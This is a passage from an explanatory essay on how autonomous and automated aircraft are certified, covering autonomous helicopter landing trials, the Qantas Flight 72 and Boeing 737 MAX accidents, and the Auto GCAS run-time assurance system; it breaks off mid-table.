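The pilot also makes decisions that software would otherwise have to make. Costello's remark about the state space is the most direct evidence for this, and the Navy's uncrewed aircraft illustrate it. If the Fire Scout, a large helicopter, loses its radio link, it flies to a point that its operator chose before the flight and lands there without examining the ground. Testers have to show that it can reach the point and land, but they do not have to test how well it chooses between a field and a car park, because it never makes that choice. The developers of the X-47, an experimental jet that landed on an aircraft carrier in 2013, likewise programmed a fixed response to each emergency, and a human could override the computer while the link lasted. These predictable responses helped the developers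 obtain a limited clearance.

A third effect is that certification can rely on the operator to handle off-nominal conditions. The operator has to notice that something is wrong, disconnect the automatic system and return the aircraft to safety. In its 2015 strategy, the Department of Defense listed six gaps in the existing methods, two of which describe this reliance. Under gap 4, its working group observed that certification is often based on the assumption that the operator can compensate for *brittleness*, the inability of software to cope with errors or new situations. Under gap 5, it described the operator as the "ultimate monitor, kill switch, and recovery mechanism" for brittle automation.

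The Navy's automatic carrier landing system can bring a jet down on a moving deck without any input from the pilot. Costello reports that a full certification of the equipment on a carrier takes 30 to 40 flight hours. The main measure is the average point at which the jet's hook touches the deck. Testers must show with 95 per cent confidence that this average lies within 15 feet of the target. They can learn little from an average about the rare approach that goes badly wrong. Even if they flew 40 hours without a failure, the rule of three would allow them to claim only that the system fails less than once in about 13 hours.

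The Navy relies on the pilot as well as the engineers' evidence about the design. The pilot must guard the controls throughout the approach and take over if anything seems wrong. Except in an emergency, only pilots who have completed at least one six-month deployment at sea may make automatic landings, because a newer pilot might not recognise an unsafe approach.

Pilot training and qualification provide part of the assurance that engineers would otherwise have to supply. The National Research Council, which advises the US government, made this point in a 2014 report on civil aviation that the Department of Defense quotes under gap 4. In the twentieth century, almost all the intelligence in an aviation system belonged to its human operators. Authorities could assess the aircraft and the crew separately because the standards for each were mostly independent. This presumably saved work, just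 as testing a machine's parts separately does, because the numbers of trials are added instead of multiplied.

The National Research Council argued that this approach no longer works when the intelligence is divided between the crew and the software. Even with a good method of checking the software, authorities would still have to assess the crew and software together. The Qantas Flight 72 and Boeing 737 MAX accidents severely tested this kind of reliance on crews. The Pentagon's working group added that operators will find it harder to understand and correct software as its decisions become less predictable, especially if they are only in intermittent contact with it. The group concluded that relying on operators alone for monitoring and recovery would become neither feasible nor safe.

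### A helicopter that chooses its landing site

Naval pilots assess an unprepared landing site, such as an open field beside a road or a gap between buildings in a city, with a checklist called SWEEP (size and slope, wind, elevation, escape route and power). Costello and Xu turned the checklist into a specification for software that picks a site, runs the checks, plans a route in and repeats the checks during the descent. In this form of run-time assurance, the software may choose any landing site that passes every check, but it abandons the approach and returns to a set point if any check fails.

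In his dissertation, Costello reduces the initial decision to eight yes-or-no assessments. These have only 2⁸ = 256 possible outcomes, all of which he lists in an appendix. Costello and Xu also built a simplified model in a theorem prover, a program that checks each step of a proof. When they applied the model to 11 imaginary sites, it accepted the one that met every condition and rejected the other ten, which each failed one condition. Four senior officers who helped to define the requirements agreed that the resulting procedure adequately represented a qualified pilot's behaviour, provided its assumptions were valid.

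Most of the difficulty is in the assumptions. One is that the software can correctly classify an obstruction as a threat or no threat. The model thus reduces every possible arrangement of bushes, rocks, people and equipment, in every kind of light, to a single yes-or-no answer. Costello and Xu acknowledge that their assumptions still involve judgement calls and that their model falls short of a full formal verification.

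Under a contract with the Office of Naval Research, the American aerospace company Aurora Flight Sciences fitted a UH-1 helicopter with software that could choose a landing site. The helicopter used lidar, which measures distances with laser pulses, to build a three-dimensional map of the ground. The software checked each site's size, slope, obstacles, wind and escape route. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates American civil aviation, let the helicopter fly only with a qualified helicopter aircraft commander on board. One test pilot filled that role on all 21 flights, watching the software's decisions and taking over when necessary.

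Costello and colleagues, who included a test pilot from Aurora, analysed the flights to see whether the Navy's existing methods could support a clearance. They treated six flights as developmental tests and fifteen as operational tests. The exercise was hypothetical because Aurora had built the system as a demonstration and never intended it for service.

The six controlled flights took place at the Quantico Marine Corps base in Virginia in December 2017 and January 2018. The contract required a clear circle ten metres in radius on a slope of less than three degrees, with another ten metres between the circle and the nearest obstacle. The test team set out hard plastic equipment cases in known positions to see whether the software would avoid them. During some approaches, someone drove a golf cart into the landing site, and the helicopter had to break off and fly its escape route.

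Costello and colleagues required 25 landings without a safety problem. The helicopter made 33 and turned away when the golf cart appeared, so they judged that it had passed. By the rule of three, 33 successes show only that the failure rate is below about 9 per cent at sites like those in the trials. Requiring 25 safe landings is a sensible contract check when a qualified pilot will still handle what the trials did not cover, but those landings would be very weak evidence that the helicopter is safe with nobody on board.

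The safety pilot had to intervene even in these controlled conditions. Once the software found an acceptable site, it stopped looking for a better one. On the first flight, it chose one site too close to a road and another too close to people on the ground. Both met the contract's requirements, but the pilot took over and landed elsewhere. On another flight, senior officers were waiting to inspect the helicopter. Nobody had programmed the software to take them into account, so the pilot landed closer to them.

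A more serious intervention took place away from the landing site. Costello's dissertation reports that on 23 January 2018 the software's picture of its surroundings was wrong, and the helicopter would have flown into trees if the pilot had not taken control. The landing record for that day lists seven landings and no approaches aborted by the pilot. It omits the intervention because it covers only one part of the flight. Anyone who saw only that record would greatly overestimate how safely the software could fly by itself.

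The fifteen operational flights took place in April and May 2018 at Twentynine Palms, a Marine Corps base in the California desert. Marines on an exercise chose most of the landing sites to suit their needs, and nobody cleared the brush. For these flights, Costello and colleagues compared the software's choices with the safety pilot's opinion. They report 46 autonomous landings, but their flight-by-flight table adds up to 47.

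Engineers had worried that dust thrown up by the rotor would block the lidar and make the helicopter abandon safe landings, but this did not happen. On one flight, the helicopter landed in what the pilot considered a full brownout, in which dust hides the ground from the crew.

Ordinary bushes caused more trouble. On the first desert flight, the software found an acceptable landing spot at only two of four sites. The pilot thought the helicopter could have landed at the other two with careful judgement and help from the crew. The software treated any object about 11 inches high as an obstacle and ruled out the ground around it. Many of these objects were small shrubs or tumbleweeds, which a pilot would have ignored because the rotor's downwash would blow them aside. When Marines needed water at a site with thick vegetation, the software found nowhere to land, so the pilot landed manually.

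On another flight, Marines had marked the landing spot on a dirt runway with sandbags, as their standard procedure required. The software classified the sandbags as an obstruction and chose a different spot. The pilot took over and landed at the marked spot so that the helicopter could refuel.

Costello and colleagues concluded that the system was unsuitable for the mission and that the Navy would not clear it. The senior officers they consulted, who qualify human pilots, all agreed that it could not make decisions reserved for a qualified pilot. But the researchers state that none of its decisions in the desert would have created an unsafe condition. Its main fault there was rejecting places where a pilot could land.

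The wide safety margin explains many of these refusals. With a smaller margin the helicopter could use more sites, but its software would then have to distinguish a harmless bush from a dangerous rock. The margin kept the helicopter safe without that ability, but it left some Marines without supplies unless a pilot stepped in. Changing the margin would not have solved the problem with the sandbags, because the software needed to recognise them as a signal. In the controlled tests, the testers had varied only the positions of obstacles, not their meaning.

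The desert results depend heavily on the opinion of one safety pilot. A committee of flight-test experts reviewed the data, but the researchers did not ask other pilots to assess the same sites independently. Some might have rejected a site that the safety pilot considered usable. The study therefore gives clear examples of the software lacking judgement, but it does not measure how much worse the software was than a typical pilot.

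### The pilot's own state space

A critic could object that pilots have never passed the kind of test that software would have to pass under this argument. A pilot's memories, moods and degrees of fatigue form a far larger state space than any landing program's, and the required flight hours sample only a tiny part of it. Even if a candidate made no serious error in 500 hours, the rule of three would support only the claim that the candidate's rate of such errors is below about one per 167 hours.

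The best reply is that authorities already know a great deal about people before the examination. This reply is inferred from how the Navy qualifies its pilots, and Costello does not make it. Littlewood and Strigini showed that a short test can justify high confidence only if there is already good reason for it, and long experience with earlier pilots is part of that reason. A candidate who can tell a bush from a rock near San Diego can almost certainly do so at Twentynine Palms. Examiners have no such grounds for trusting new software, so the same score in the same examination would be weaker evidence about a machine. This is a difficulty for proposals to license machines as authorities license pilots.

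Examiners can also explore a candidate's reasoning. Costello sat in on three oral boards, which typically lasted about two hours. A junior officer asked about the helicopter's limits and procedures, and more senior officers described difficult situations and asked what the candidate would do. A few questions cover very little of what may happen in the air, but examiners learn more from them than from the same number of random trials because they can follow up a doubtful answer and find out whether the candidate guessed.

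Responsibility is another reason for accepting pilots. The pilot answers for the safety of the aircraft, and the commanding officer answers for trusting the pilot. A pilot on board also has a strong personal interest in landing safely. Responsibility and self-interest encourage care, and responsibility makes clear whom to hold accountable after a mistake, but neither shows that mistakes are rare. For most of aviation's history, no machine could have replaced the pilot's judgement, which helps explain why authorities accepted human pilots but is not evidence that the pilots were safe enough.

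Qualification does not guarantee that a pilot will perform this task safely. Costello and Xu mention several fatal accidents over about fifteen years in which naval aviators' decisions led to failed landings at unprepared sites. They give no accident rate, so it is impossible to say whether a cautious machine that refused more sites would save lives overall.

The qualification process is also uneven. A superior officer can waive the minimum flight hours if the mission requires it and the pilot has shown enough ability. Oral boards vary with the squadron's mission and the examiners' experience, and squadron leadership changes every 15 months. Two commanding officers could reasonably disagree about the same candidate, and the Navy has no objective measure to settle it. Costello's own observations cover only two squadrons.

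*Situational awareness* is an accurate understanding of what is happening around the aircraft and what will happen next. Costello describes it as largely subjective and hard to measure, and observes that a pilot whose awareness is poor may not know it. This is a particular weakness when the authorities rely on the pilot to detect faults in an automatic system. Skill at flying also does not guarantee skill at monitoring, which the Navy implicitly recognises by barring newer pilots from automatic carrier landings.

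If software has to match a qualified pilot, its testers face all these uncertainties about what a qualified pilot is. Costello and colleagues see a hopeful precedent in aircraft handling. In the 1920s and 1930s, engineers doubted that they could write objective design standards for something as subjective as how an aircraft felt to fly. Test pilots later adopted the Cooper-Harper scale, a standard way to rate how easily they could control an aircraft, and engineers related the ratings to measurable properties of the aircraft's motion.

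Costello tried something similar for situational awareness. He simulated an uncrewed aircraft that tracks an approaching enemy with radar and an infrared sensor. Each sensor could be wrong about the enemy's direction, elevation angle or distance. He ran all 729 combinations of these six errors at three levels each and derived equations that predict the error in the estimated position. Experts then decided how large that error could become before the aircraft could no longer judge when to withdraw. Testers could use such a limit instead of relying on a general impression that the aircraft knows what is going on. But the limit covers only the accuracy of a position, and the helicopter at Twentynine Palms had located the sandbags correctly.

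## Qantas Flight 72 and the Boeing 737 MAX

Civil authorities, much like the Navy, certify airliners on the understanding that engineers have shown the aircraft to be safe with a qualified crew at the controls. Aircraft of two certified designs later entered states their makers had never tested. In October 2008, the flight control computers of a Qantas Airbus A330 twice forced the nose down during cruise, and the crew landed with everyone alive. In October 2018 and March 2019, two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed soon after take-off because software repeatedly pushed their noses down, and all 346 people on board died.

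In all three accidents, the software responded to a false reading of the *angle of attack*, the angle at which the wing meets the oncoming air. An A330 in cruise has an angle of attack of two or three degrees. If the angle becomes too steep, the wing stalls and loses lift, and the remedy is to lower the nose. Software that does this automatically can prevent a stall, but a false reading can make it push the nose down when the aircraft is flying normally.

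### The gap in the Airbus filter

Flight 72 left Singapore for Perth on 7 October 2008 with 303 passengers and 12 crew. The Australian Transport Safety Bureau (ATSB) spent three years investigating the accident that occurred on the flight. Its *In-flight upset* (2011) traces the accident to a gap in how the aircraft's computers filtered bad data.

On an A330, most of the pilots' controls have no mechanical link to the wings and tail. Computers receive the pilots' commands and move the control surfaces by electrical signals, within limits that prevent a stall. Three air data units, each with its own sensors, supply the computers with airspeed, altitude, angle of attack and other data.

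For most of these quantities the computers used the median of the three readings, so that one faulty unit could have little effect. Angle of attack needed different treatment because sensor 1 was on the left of the fuselage, while sensors 2 and 3 were close together on the right. If the aircraft slipped sideways through the air, the two on the right could agree and both be wrong. Airbus therefore programmed the computers to use the average of units 1 and 2, with extra checks.

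The computers compared each unit's reading with the median 25 times a second. If a unit's reading stayed too far from the median for more than one second, they ignored that unit for the rest of the flight. If the reading from unit 1 or unit 2 strayed too far even briefly, they stored the last good value and used it for 1.2 seconds. They then took a single average of the current readings from units 1 and 2, without comparing it with the median or applying the usual limit on how quickly the value could change.

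This dealt with nearly every error. A single short spike had passed by the time the stored value expired, and a lasting error led the computers to reject the unit after one second. The filter failed only if one spike ended within a second and another was present exactly when the 1.2 seconds ran out. Airbus reproduced the first dive in a simulator with these values:

| Moment | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Angle the computers used |
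|---|---|---|---|
| Normal flight | 2.3° | 2.3° | 2.3° (average) |
| First spike | False value | 2.3° | 2.3° (stored) |
| Rest of the 1.2 seconds | 2.3° | 2.3° | 2.3° (stored) |
| End of the 1.2 seconds, with another spike present | 50.6° | 2.3° | 26° (unchecked average) |

On Flight 72, unit 1 began sending spikes in its data at 12:40 local time and marked them as valid. It had probably labelled the value of one quantity as another. The ATSB never established what triggered the fault. It found most possible triggers unlikely, but had too little evidence to decide whether a high-energy particle from the atmosphere had struck a chip.

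Two minutes later, two spikes occurred with the critical spacing. The computers moved the elevators, the hinged surfaces on the tail, by ten degrees. The stall protection commanded four of those degrees, and a function that counters a tendency to pitch up at high speed commanded the other six. For about 1.8 seconds, the captain's pull on his control had no effect. The nose dropped to 8.4 degrees below the horizon, and almost everyone not strapped in hit the ceiling. A milder dive followed less than three minutes later.

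The accident injured at least 110 passengers and nine crew members. Twelve people had serious injuries, and another 39 received hospital treatment. At least 60 passengers had been sitting with their seat belts unfastened.

### Why development missed the gap

Airbus introduced the gap while fixing an earlier problem with the filter. It had originally given the A330 and the four-engined A340 a filter that stored no values and was already certified on the smaller A320. In December 1991, a test flight of an A340 showed that this filter could reject the one correct reading when both right-hand sensors were temporarily wrong. Airbus redesigned the filter and added the 1.2-second memory. It judged 1.2 seconds to be the longest the aircraft could rely on an old value while manoeuvring, so it required the computers to take a new reading before they could store another. That requirement created the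 one moment when a false reading could pass unchecked.

Airbus assessed, simulated and tested the new version. Its engineers could feed false values into a simulator of the complete flight control system, which had several hundred inputs. In hindsight, the fault would have been easy to find. The computers sampled the data every 40 milliseconds, so a tester who injected two short spikes, and delayed the second by one more sample on each run, could have tried every gap up to two seconds in 50 runs. But it was hard to know beforehand that the gap was worth varying, when hundreds of other inputs could also change in value and timing.

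Nothing had drawn attention to that gap. Airbus knew that spikes occurred on many flights, but it had seen only a few on any one flight. The air data unit's manufacturer had analysed how the unit could fail, but had not listed repeated undetected spikes. Airbus also told the investigators that it was impractical to test every combination of inputs to such a complex system.

The safety assessment of the flight control system, which ran to more than 2,000 pages, identified the danger of a pitch-down command that "cannot be counteracted by the crew" and classed it as *hazardous*, the second most serious of four levels. Airbus found one way this could happen, if two air data units supplied false readings at once, and calculated the chance as less than one in a billion per flight hour. It also considered spikes from a single unit but concluded that the filter could handle them, which left its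 list of causes incomplete.

Each flight control computer had two channels that checked each other, and Airbus had separate teams write the software for each to guard against programming mistakes. But both teams worked from the same specification, which contained the gap. The channels sampled the data at slightly different times, so during the dives their results differed enough to set off fault messages and transfer control to another computer, which had the same gap. Full code coverage would not have exposed the problem either, because the code did what the specification required.

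Flight testing had almost no chance of finding the gap. Between 1992 and 2009, the A330 and A340 flew more than 28 million hours, and Flight 72 was the only known case in which the gap changed an aircraft's path. At that rate, a test programme of 5,000 hours would have had about a 1 in 5,600 chance of encountering it.

One event in 28 million hours was within the limit for a hazardous condition, which was one in 10 million hours. Airbus had set itself a stricter target of one in a billion. If the aircraft had exactly met that target, the fleet would have had less than a 3 per cent chance of one or more such events in 28 million hours. The original estimate, which covered only the cause Airbus had thought of, was therefore probably too low.

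### The landing at Learmonth

The autopilot disconnected within seconds of the first bad data, and the captain took manual control. Stall and overspeed warnings sounded repeatedly, although nothing else suggested the aircraft was too slow or too fast. The speed and altitude on the captain's display were fluctuating, so he flew by the first officer's display and the standby instruments, which were steady. He also sent for the first officer, who had just gone on a rest break. None of the messages before the nose dropped had indicated a problem with the flight controls.

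After the second dive, the crew decided to land as soon as possible at Learmonth in Western Australia, the nearest suitable airport. The screen that normally lists faults and their remedies was scrolling too fast to use. The airline's engineers, speaking to the crew by satellite phone, noticed that the fault messages had air data unit 1 in common. Their only suggestion was to switch off one of the flight control computers, which made no difference. The flight controls were in an intermediate mode, but the pilots thought the system had dropped to its most basic one.

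The captain flew by hand for the rest of the flight. He descended in wide turns in case the nose dropped again, and the crew checked the controls before going below 10,000 feet. They landed fifty minutes after the first dive, with the false warnings still sounding. They managed the situation without finding its cause, by relying on the instruments that agreed with each other and preparing for another dive. The ATSB judged their response timely and appropriate.

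The crew's contribution to the safe outcome is harder to judge, because the design had already limited the danger and the crew could not prevent the injuries. The dives were short, and the aircraft was at 37,000 feet. Near the ground, one of the two functions that pushed the nose down would not have been active, and the other would have responded only to a false reading that lasted two seconds, by which time the computers would have rejected the faulty unit. When Airbus simulated a dive from just above 500 feet, the aircraft lost less than 100 feet even if the pilots did nothing. The ATSB thought it very unlikely that the gap could have caused a worse accident. The crew still had to take over when the autopilot disconnected, decide which instruments to believe and get injured people to a hospital.

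### MCAS and the assumed pilot

The 737 MAX has larger engines than earlier 737s. During development, Boeing found that the engines and their housings tended to raise the nose further when the angle of attack was already high, so it added the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), software that lowers the nose by tilting the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail.

MCAS worked only when a pilot was flying by hand with the flaps retracted. It tilted the stabiliser if the reading from either angle-of-attack sensor exceeded a threshold, so one faulty sensor was enough to trigger it. The pilots could stop or reverse the movement with switches on their control wheels, but MCAS tilted the stabiliser again five seconds later if the reading was still too high. To stop MCAS completely, the pilots had to disconnect the electric motor with two cutout switches, after which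 they had to turn the stabiliser by hand.

Boeing had considered that MCAS might activate when it should not. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) reviewed that analysis after the accidents. Its *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019) reports that Boeing classed an unwanted activation in normal flight as *major*, one level below *hazardous* and two below *catastrophic*. A major failure may reduce control or increase the crew's workload, but it should not destroy the aircraft.

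The classification depended on how the pilots would respond. Boeing assumed that they would readily recognise an unwanted movement, could counteract it with the ordinary controls without exceptional skill or strength, and would follow the procedures they had memorised. American guidance allowed manufacturers to assume that a pilot would take "immediate action" to relieve the force on the controls. Boeing made the same assumptions when it assessed the flight controls of all its models.

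These assumptions reduced the evidence Boeing had to produce, much as a car maker needs less evidence under ISO 26262 when the driver is capable. On the numerical scale that European authorities used, a major failure could occur up to once in 100,000 flight hours, but a catastrophic one had to be rarer than once in a billion. The guidance also ruled out any design in which a single failure could be catastrophic. If Boeing had classed an unwanted MCAS activation as catastrophic, it could not have let the system depend on one sensor.

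Boeing tested the pilots' response in an engineering simulator by moving the stabiliser as far and as fast as MCAS could. The pilots saw the trim wheel turning beside them, felt the control column become heavier and saw the nose go down. They repeated the evaluation after Boeing extended MCAS to lower speeds in 2016, and the hazard rating did not change.

The simulation did not include a false angle-of-attack reading as the cause of the movement. Boeing told the NTSB that it had wanted to examine the response to an unwanted activation whatever the cause. On a real flight, a false reading also set off the stick shaker, which vibrates the control column to warn of a stall, and alerts that airspeed and altitude readings differed between the two sides of the cockpit. Boeing's safety assessment of the stabiliser did not cover these effects.

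Boeing had merged many cockpit states into one. While the stabiliser moves, the stick shaker and the two alerts can each be on or off, which gives 2³ = 8 combinations. The simulator tests covered the combination in which all three were off, but a single faulty sensor turned all three on. That combination would have been worth testing even in a very small programme. Engineers could have found it without searching the state space, by tracing what else in the cockpit used the sensor's reading. They had no reason to do so while they assumed that a pilot would respond to the moving stabiliser in the same way regardless of the other alerts.

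### Three flights with a faulty sensor

The problem first occurred on the last flight before the first accident, when the left sensor of a Lion Air 737 MAX read about 20 degrees higher than the right one. The stick shaker operated throughout the flight. The aircraft automatically pushed its nose down several times, and the pilots corrected it each time. The captain then used the cutout switches to turn off the trim motor. When he switched it back on, the problem returned almost at once, so he turned it off again and the crew completed the flight with manual trim.

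On 29 October 2018 a different crew took off from Jakarta in the same aircraft, and the sensor readings still differed by about 20 degrees. MCAS lowered the nose more than 20 times in six minutes. The pilots countered each movement but only partly corrected the last few. The aircraft crashed into the Java Sea with 189 people on board.

Nine days later the FAA issued an emergency directive, describing the effects of a false angle of attack and instructing pilots to set the switches to cutout and leave them there. On 10 March 2019 the left sensor of an Ethiopian Airlines 737 MAX read 59 degrees higher than the right one soon after take-off from Addis Ababa. The crew discussed the cutout switches and apparently used them, but by then the aircraft was badly out of trim and they had to keep pulling to hold it level. The flight data indicate that the motor was reconnected about half a minute before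 the crash. MCAS then moved the stabilizer once more and the aircraft dived, killing all 157 people on board.

The NTSB found that the pilots responded differently on all three flights and never in the way the safety assessment required. They had the means to stop MCAS, and the first Lion Air crew did so by cutting off the motor, but only after several activations, and they later reconnected it. AIN's *Test Assumptions Faulty During 737 Max Design, Says NTSB* (2019) quotes the NTSB's chairman, Robert Sumwalt, as saying that crews "did not react in the ways Boeing and the FAA assumed they would".

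### Checking assumptions about pilots

Checking such an assumption thoroughly with statistics would take an enormous number of pilots. Suppose a false activation occurs once in 100,000 flight hours and destroys the aircraft whenever the crew mishandles it. To keep such crashes below one in a billion hours, crews must mishandle no more than one activation in 10,000. By the rule of three, testers would need about 30,000 simulator sessions without a failure to show this. If activations occurred once in 10 million hours, 300 sessions would be enough, but each would still need a crew that did not expect the false activation.

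Regulators knew about the weakness before Boeing designed the MAX. A 2002 study by the FAA and the industry found no method for estimating how likely pilots were to make errors with a particular design, and found the non-numerical methods unsatisfactory. The regulations already required manufacturers to consider the warnings a crew would receive, but the guidance did not make clear what to do when one failure produced several warnings at once.

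In 2019 the NTSB recommended that Boeing and other manufacturers reassess any design for which they had assumed that pilots would respond immediately and correctly to a failure, taking into account every alert that might accompany it. It also asked the FAA to develop validated methods for checking such assumptions and to require cockpit systems that direct pilots to the most urgent action. In 2020 Congress passed the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act, which called for manufacturers to document failure modes and pilot response times clearly.

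In August 2024, the FAA issued a new rule, *System Safety Assessments* (2024), and accompanying guidance, *System Design and Analysis* (2024), which replaces a version from 1988. The rule standardizes the criteria for assessing aircraft systems, including flight controls. Manufacturers may choose another way to comply with it, but those who follow the guidance and rely on a crew's response must check that the aircraft provides the expected warning, that the crew will recognise it, and that they can reasonably be expected to complete the right action in time.

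Pilots, engineers and human factors specialists carry out this review. In complex situations they may need to confirm their conclusions in a simulator or in flight. If the crew might not respond in time, the manufacturer has to work out the consequences and decide whether to change the task or the system. Under the guidance, manufacturers should also justify the assumptions in their analysis. If they cannot validate an assumption, they should add a safety margin or show that the result does not depend on it.

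These checks apply directly to what went wrong with MCAS, but they do not produce a failure rate for pilots. The FAA still considers it infeasible to calculate the probability of crew error. If reviewers find that the crew can recognise the warning and that the workload is not excessive, the manufacturer may assume that the crew will complete the corrective action successfully. A response that works nine times out of ten could therefore receive the same credit as one that works every time, if the reviewers do not notice the difference. The review can also miss problems in situations that the reviewers do not consider.

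*Survey of Human Models for Verification of Human-Machine Systems* (Wang and Pinto, 2023) describes a similar weakness across the field. Safety analysts have traditionally included the operator only as someone who reduces the harm from a machine's failures, although operators fail too. To simulate an aircraft and its crew together, or to prove that they are safe, engineers need a model of the crew that includes how it can fail. Such a model is much harder to build than a model of the aircraft because it depends on workload, trust and awareness, which nobody can measure directly. Even the pilot-response models that engineers use for collision avoidance cover only a narrow part of a pilot's behaviour.

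### Comparing the two designs

Airbus and Boeing made opposite assumptions about the crew. Airbus assumed that pilots could not counteract the pitch-down, so it did not rely on them and set a demanding target for the software. Its tests still missed a combination that nobody had thought of, and the crew of Flight 72 limited the harm when it occurred. Boeing assumed, without testing it, that pilots would counteract MCAS, so it rated the hazard lower and left the accompanying alerts out of its tests.

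The Qantas aircraft pushed its nose down twice, for less than three seconds each time, and its pilots had 37,000 feet in which to recover. The Lion Air and Ethiopian crews had just taken off, and MCAS kept activating. The different outcomes therefore do not show that the Qantas pilots were more skilful. In June 2009, an Air France A330 crashed into the Atlantic after its airspeed probes became blocked. According to the NTSB, French investigators found that the successive failure messages had not helped the crew diagnose the problem quickly. Qualified pilots can handle some states that nobody tested, but these accidents give no basis for estimating how many.

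### Unrecorded recoveries

Accident reports are a poor guide to how often pilots succeed, because investigators usually begin only after something has gone badly wrong. If crews corrected 99 of every 100 dangerous failures and the hundredth caused a crash, a researcher who read only the crash reports would conclude that crews always fail. The reports also omit successes by automatic systems, since there may be no investigation when software prevents a stall and nobody is hurt. Researchers therefore cannot use the reports to tell whether pilots or software prevent more accidents.

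The crew recovered from a false MCAS activation on one of the three MAX flights investigated, but one in three is not a reliable estimate of how often crews can cope with such a failure. The NTSB examined the successful flight because the same aircraft crashed on its next one. If mechanics had replaced the sensor between the two flights, the recovery might never have appeared in an accident report.

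A recovery can also hide a fault from the people who need to know about it. The ATSB identified two other occasions on which an air data unit had behaved as it did on Flight 72, neither of which caused a dive. One, in September 2006, involved the same unit on the same aircraft. The unit returned to normal after someone switched it off and on again, and stayed in service for another two years. Airbus told investigators it had not known of any such failure before October 2008.

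## Automatic collision avoidance

The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS), an American system, takes control of a fighter aircraft that is about to hit the ground and pulls it up. Its developers have kept count of the crashes it has prevented, which seldom appear in accident reports. ACAS X, a family of systems from the FAA, helps prevent collisions between aircraft by advising pilots to climb or descend. An uncrewed aircraft can follow this advice automatically. Each system makes one narrow decision and leaves the rest of the flight to someone else, so engineers can check that decision far more thoroughly than a whole autonomous aircraft.

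### Pulling up an F-16

Fighter pilots sometimes fly an undamaged aircraft into the ground. A hard turn can drain blood from a pilot's brain and make the pilot pass out, and an unconscious pilot cannot act as the fallback. Other pilots lose track of which way is up, or concentrate too long on a target. Weber (2024), in *Auto GCAS-ACAS-ICAS*, attributes 26 per cent of aircraft losses and 75 per cent of F-16 pilot deaths to crashes of this kind.

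Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS* describes software that predicts a collision from the aircraft's position, its performance and a digital terrain map. Because the software waits until the last moment to act, it has to calculate the path the aircraft would follow if the recovery began immediately and compare that path with the ground ahead. When there is barely enough room left, it rolls the wings level and pulls up at 5g, five times the force of gravity. The pilot does not have to do anything but can override the system.

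The recovery is the same whether the aircraft is banked, diving or upside down. If the software could choose between manoeuvres, testers would have to check how it chose as well as each manoeuvre. A single recovery has a drawback in a narrow valley, where a turn might sometimes clear the terrain by more.

Air Combat Command, which is responsible for the US Air Force's fighters, says the system should activate only when necessary to prevent a collision with the ground. F-16 pilots fly low and dive at targets on purpose, so an early intervention could ruin an attack. An unnecessary 5g pull could also be dangerous, for example in close formation. Waiting until the last moment helps distinguish deliberate flying from an accident, because a conscious pilot who meant to pull out would normally have started by then.

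### Flight tests and saves

Auto GCAS grew out of nearly three decades of research by Lockheed Martin, the Air Force Research Laboratory and NASA. They began flight tests with an F-16D in 2009 at Edwards Air Force Base in California. The base credits its 416th Flight Test Squadron with proving the system. A pilot from the squadron and a photographer had died in 2001 when a jet without Auto GCAS flew into the ground.

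The Air Force began fitting the system to its F-16s in September 2014. Air & Space Forces Magazine reports that two F-16 pilots died in crashes of this kind in the last two months of that year, and that the system saved two others within four months of its introduction. In a later case, a student pilot training with the Arizona Air National Guard lost consciousness during a high-speed manoeuvre. The software rolled the aircraft upright and began to pull up, and the student then regained consciousness and pulled harder.

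The official counts of aircraft and pilots saved differ slightly. The Air Force Research Laboratory's undated summary, *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance*, gives 11 aircraft and 12 pilots since September 2014, while Lockheed Martin gives 12 aircraft and 13 pilots. In December 2026, the head of Lockheed Martin's Israeli division repeated the company's figures as a minimum when she announced that Israel would fit the system to its F-16s, according to NEWSru.co.il's *Израильские F-16 оснастят американской системой предотвращения столкновения с землей* (2026). Before the system entered service, DefenceTalk reported a forecast that it would save 14 aircraft and 10 people over the remaining life of the American F-16 fleet. By either count, it has already saved more people than forecast.

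Some of those pilots might have recovered without help, but one who was unconscious and heading for the ground almost certainly would not. The saves are good evidence that the system prevents deaths, but weaker evidence of how often it works. The Air Force Research Laboratory claims that the system can prevent 98 per cent of fatal F-16 crashes of this kind. Even if it had never failed when a pilot needed it, 12 successes in a row would show with 95 per cent confidence only that it works at least 78 per cent of the time. Showing a rate of 98 per cent with the same confidence would take about 150 saves without a failure, so the claim must depend largely on other evidence.

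Lockheed Martin reports that more than 600 American F-16s carry the system, and the Air Force Research Laboratory says it moved to the newer F-35 in 2019. In *Airmen work on the life-saving automatic ground collision avoidance system* (2026), Air Education and Training Command says the Air Force is still expanding and upgrading the F-16 version. The US Navy plans to install it on two of its carrier jets, the Super Hornet and the Growler, according to Aviation Week's *U.S. Navy Set To Install Auto GCAS For F/A-18E/Fs, EA-18s*.

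Taiwan's experience shows how hard it can be to move a proven system to a different aircraft. Chin (2026) reports in *All F-16s to get ground collision avoidance systems* that 139 of Taiwan's older F-16s still lacked Auto GCAS in January 2026, when one of them disappeared over the sea. The system needs digital flight controls, and the older jets have analogue ones. 自由時報 reports in *F-16「自動防撞地系統」測試中 我曾call美空軍上將要求「加速」* (2026) that the United States released new flight-control software for testing in July. Even if the pull-up looks the same on both types, engineers have to show again that the new combination of computers and controls can perform it.

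### How run-time assurance works

Auto GCAS is an example of run-time assurance, in which a simple monitor can override a complex controller. *Verification and Validation of Complex and Autonomous Systems* (Gross, 2016) divides such a system into an unverified controller, a verified controller and a decision module that selects which one moves the aircraft's control surfaces. The decision module contains a monitor that checks for danger and a switch that hands over control.

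On an F-16, the pilot plays the role of the unverified controller. The monitor compares the recovery path with the terrain, and the backup controller rolls the wings level and pulls up. This reverses the usual arrangement on crewed aircraft, where a pilot watches the software and takes over if it fails. In principle, engineers could replace the pilot with a learned program and keep the same monitor, switch and backup.

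A simplified example in one dimension shows how little the monitor needs to know. Suppose an aircraft is descending towards flat ground at v metres a second. The aircraft takes t seconds to roll level and build up the pull, and its descent speed stays the same during that time. The pull then slows the descent by a metres a second, every second. The monitor must hand over control at a height of

h = v × t + v² / 2a + b

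Here v × t is the height lost before the pull takes effect, v² / 2a is the height lost while the pull stops the descent, and b is a safety margin. A 5g pull produces an upward acceleration of about 4g, or 40 metres per second squared, because gravity cancels one g. With a delay of one second and a margin of 25 metres, the results are:

| Descent speed | Lost before the pull | Lost during the pull | Margin | Takeover height |
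|---|---|---|---|---|
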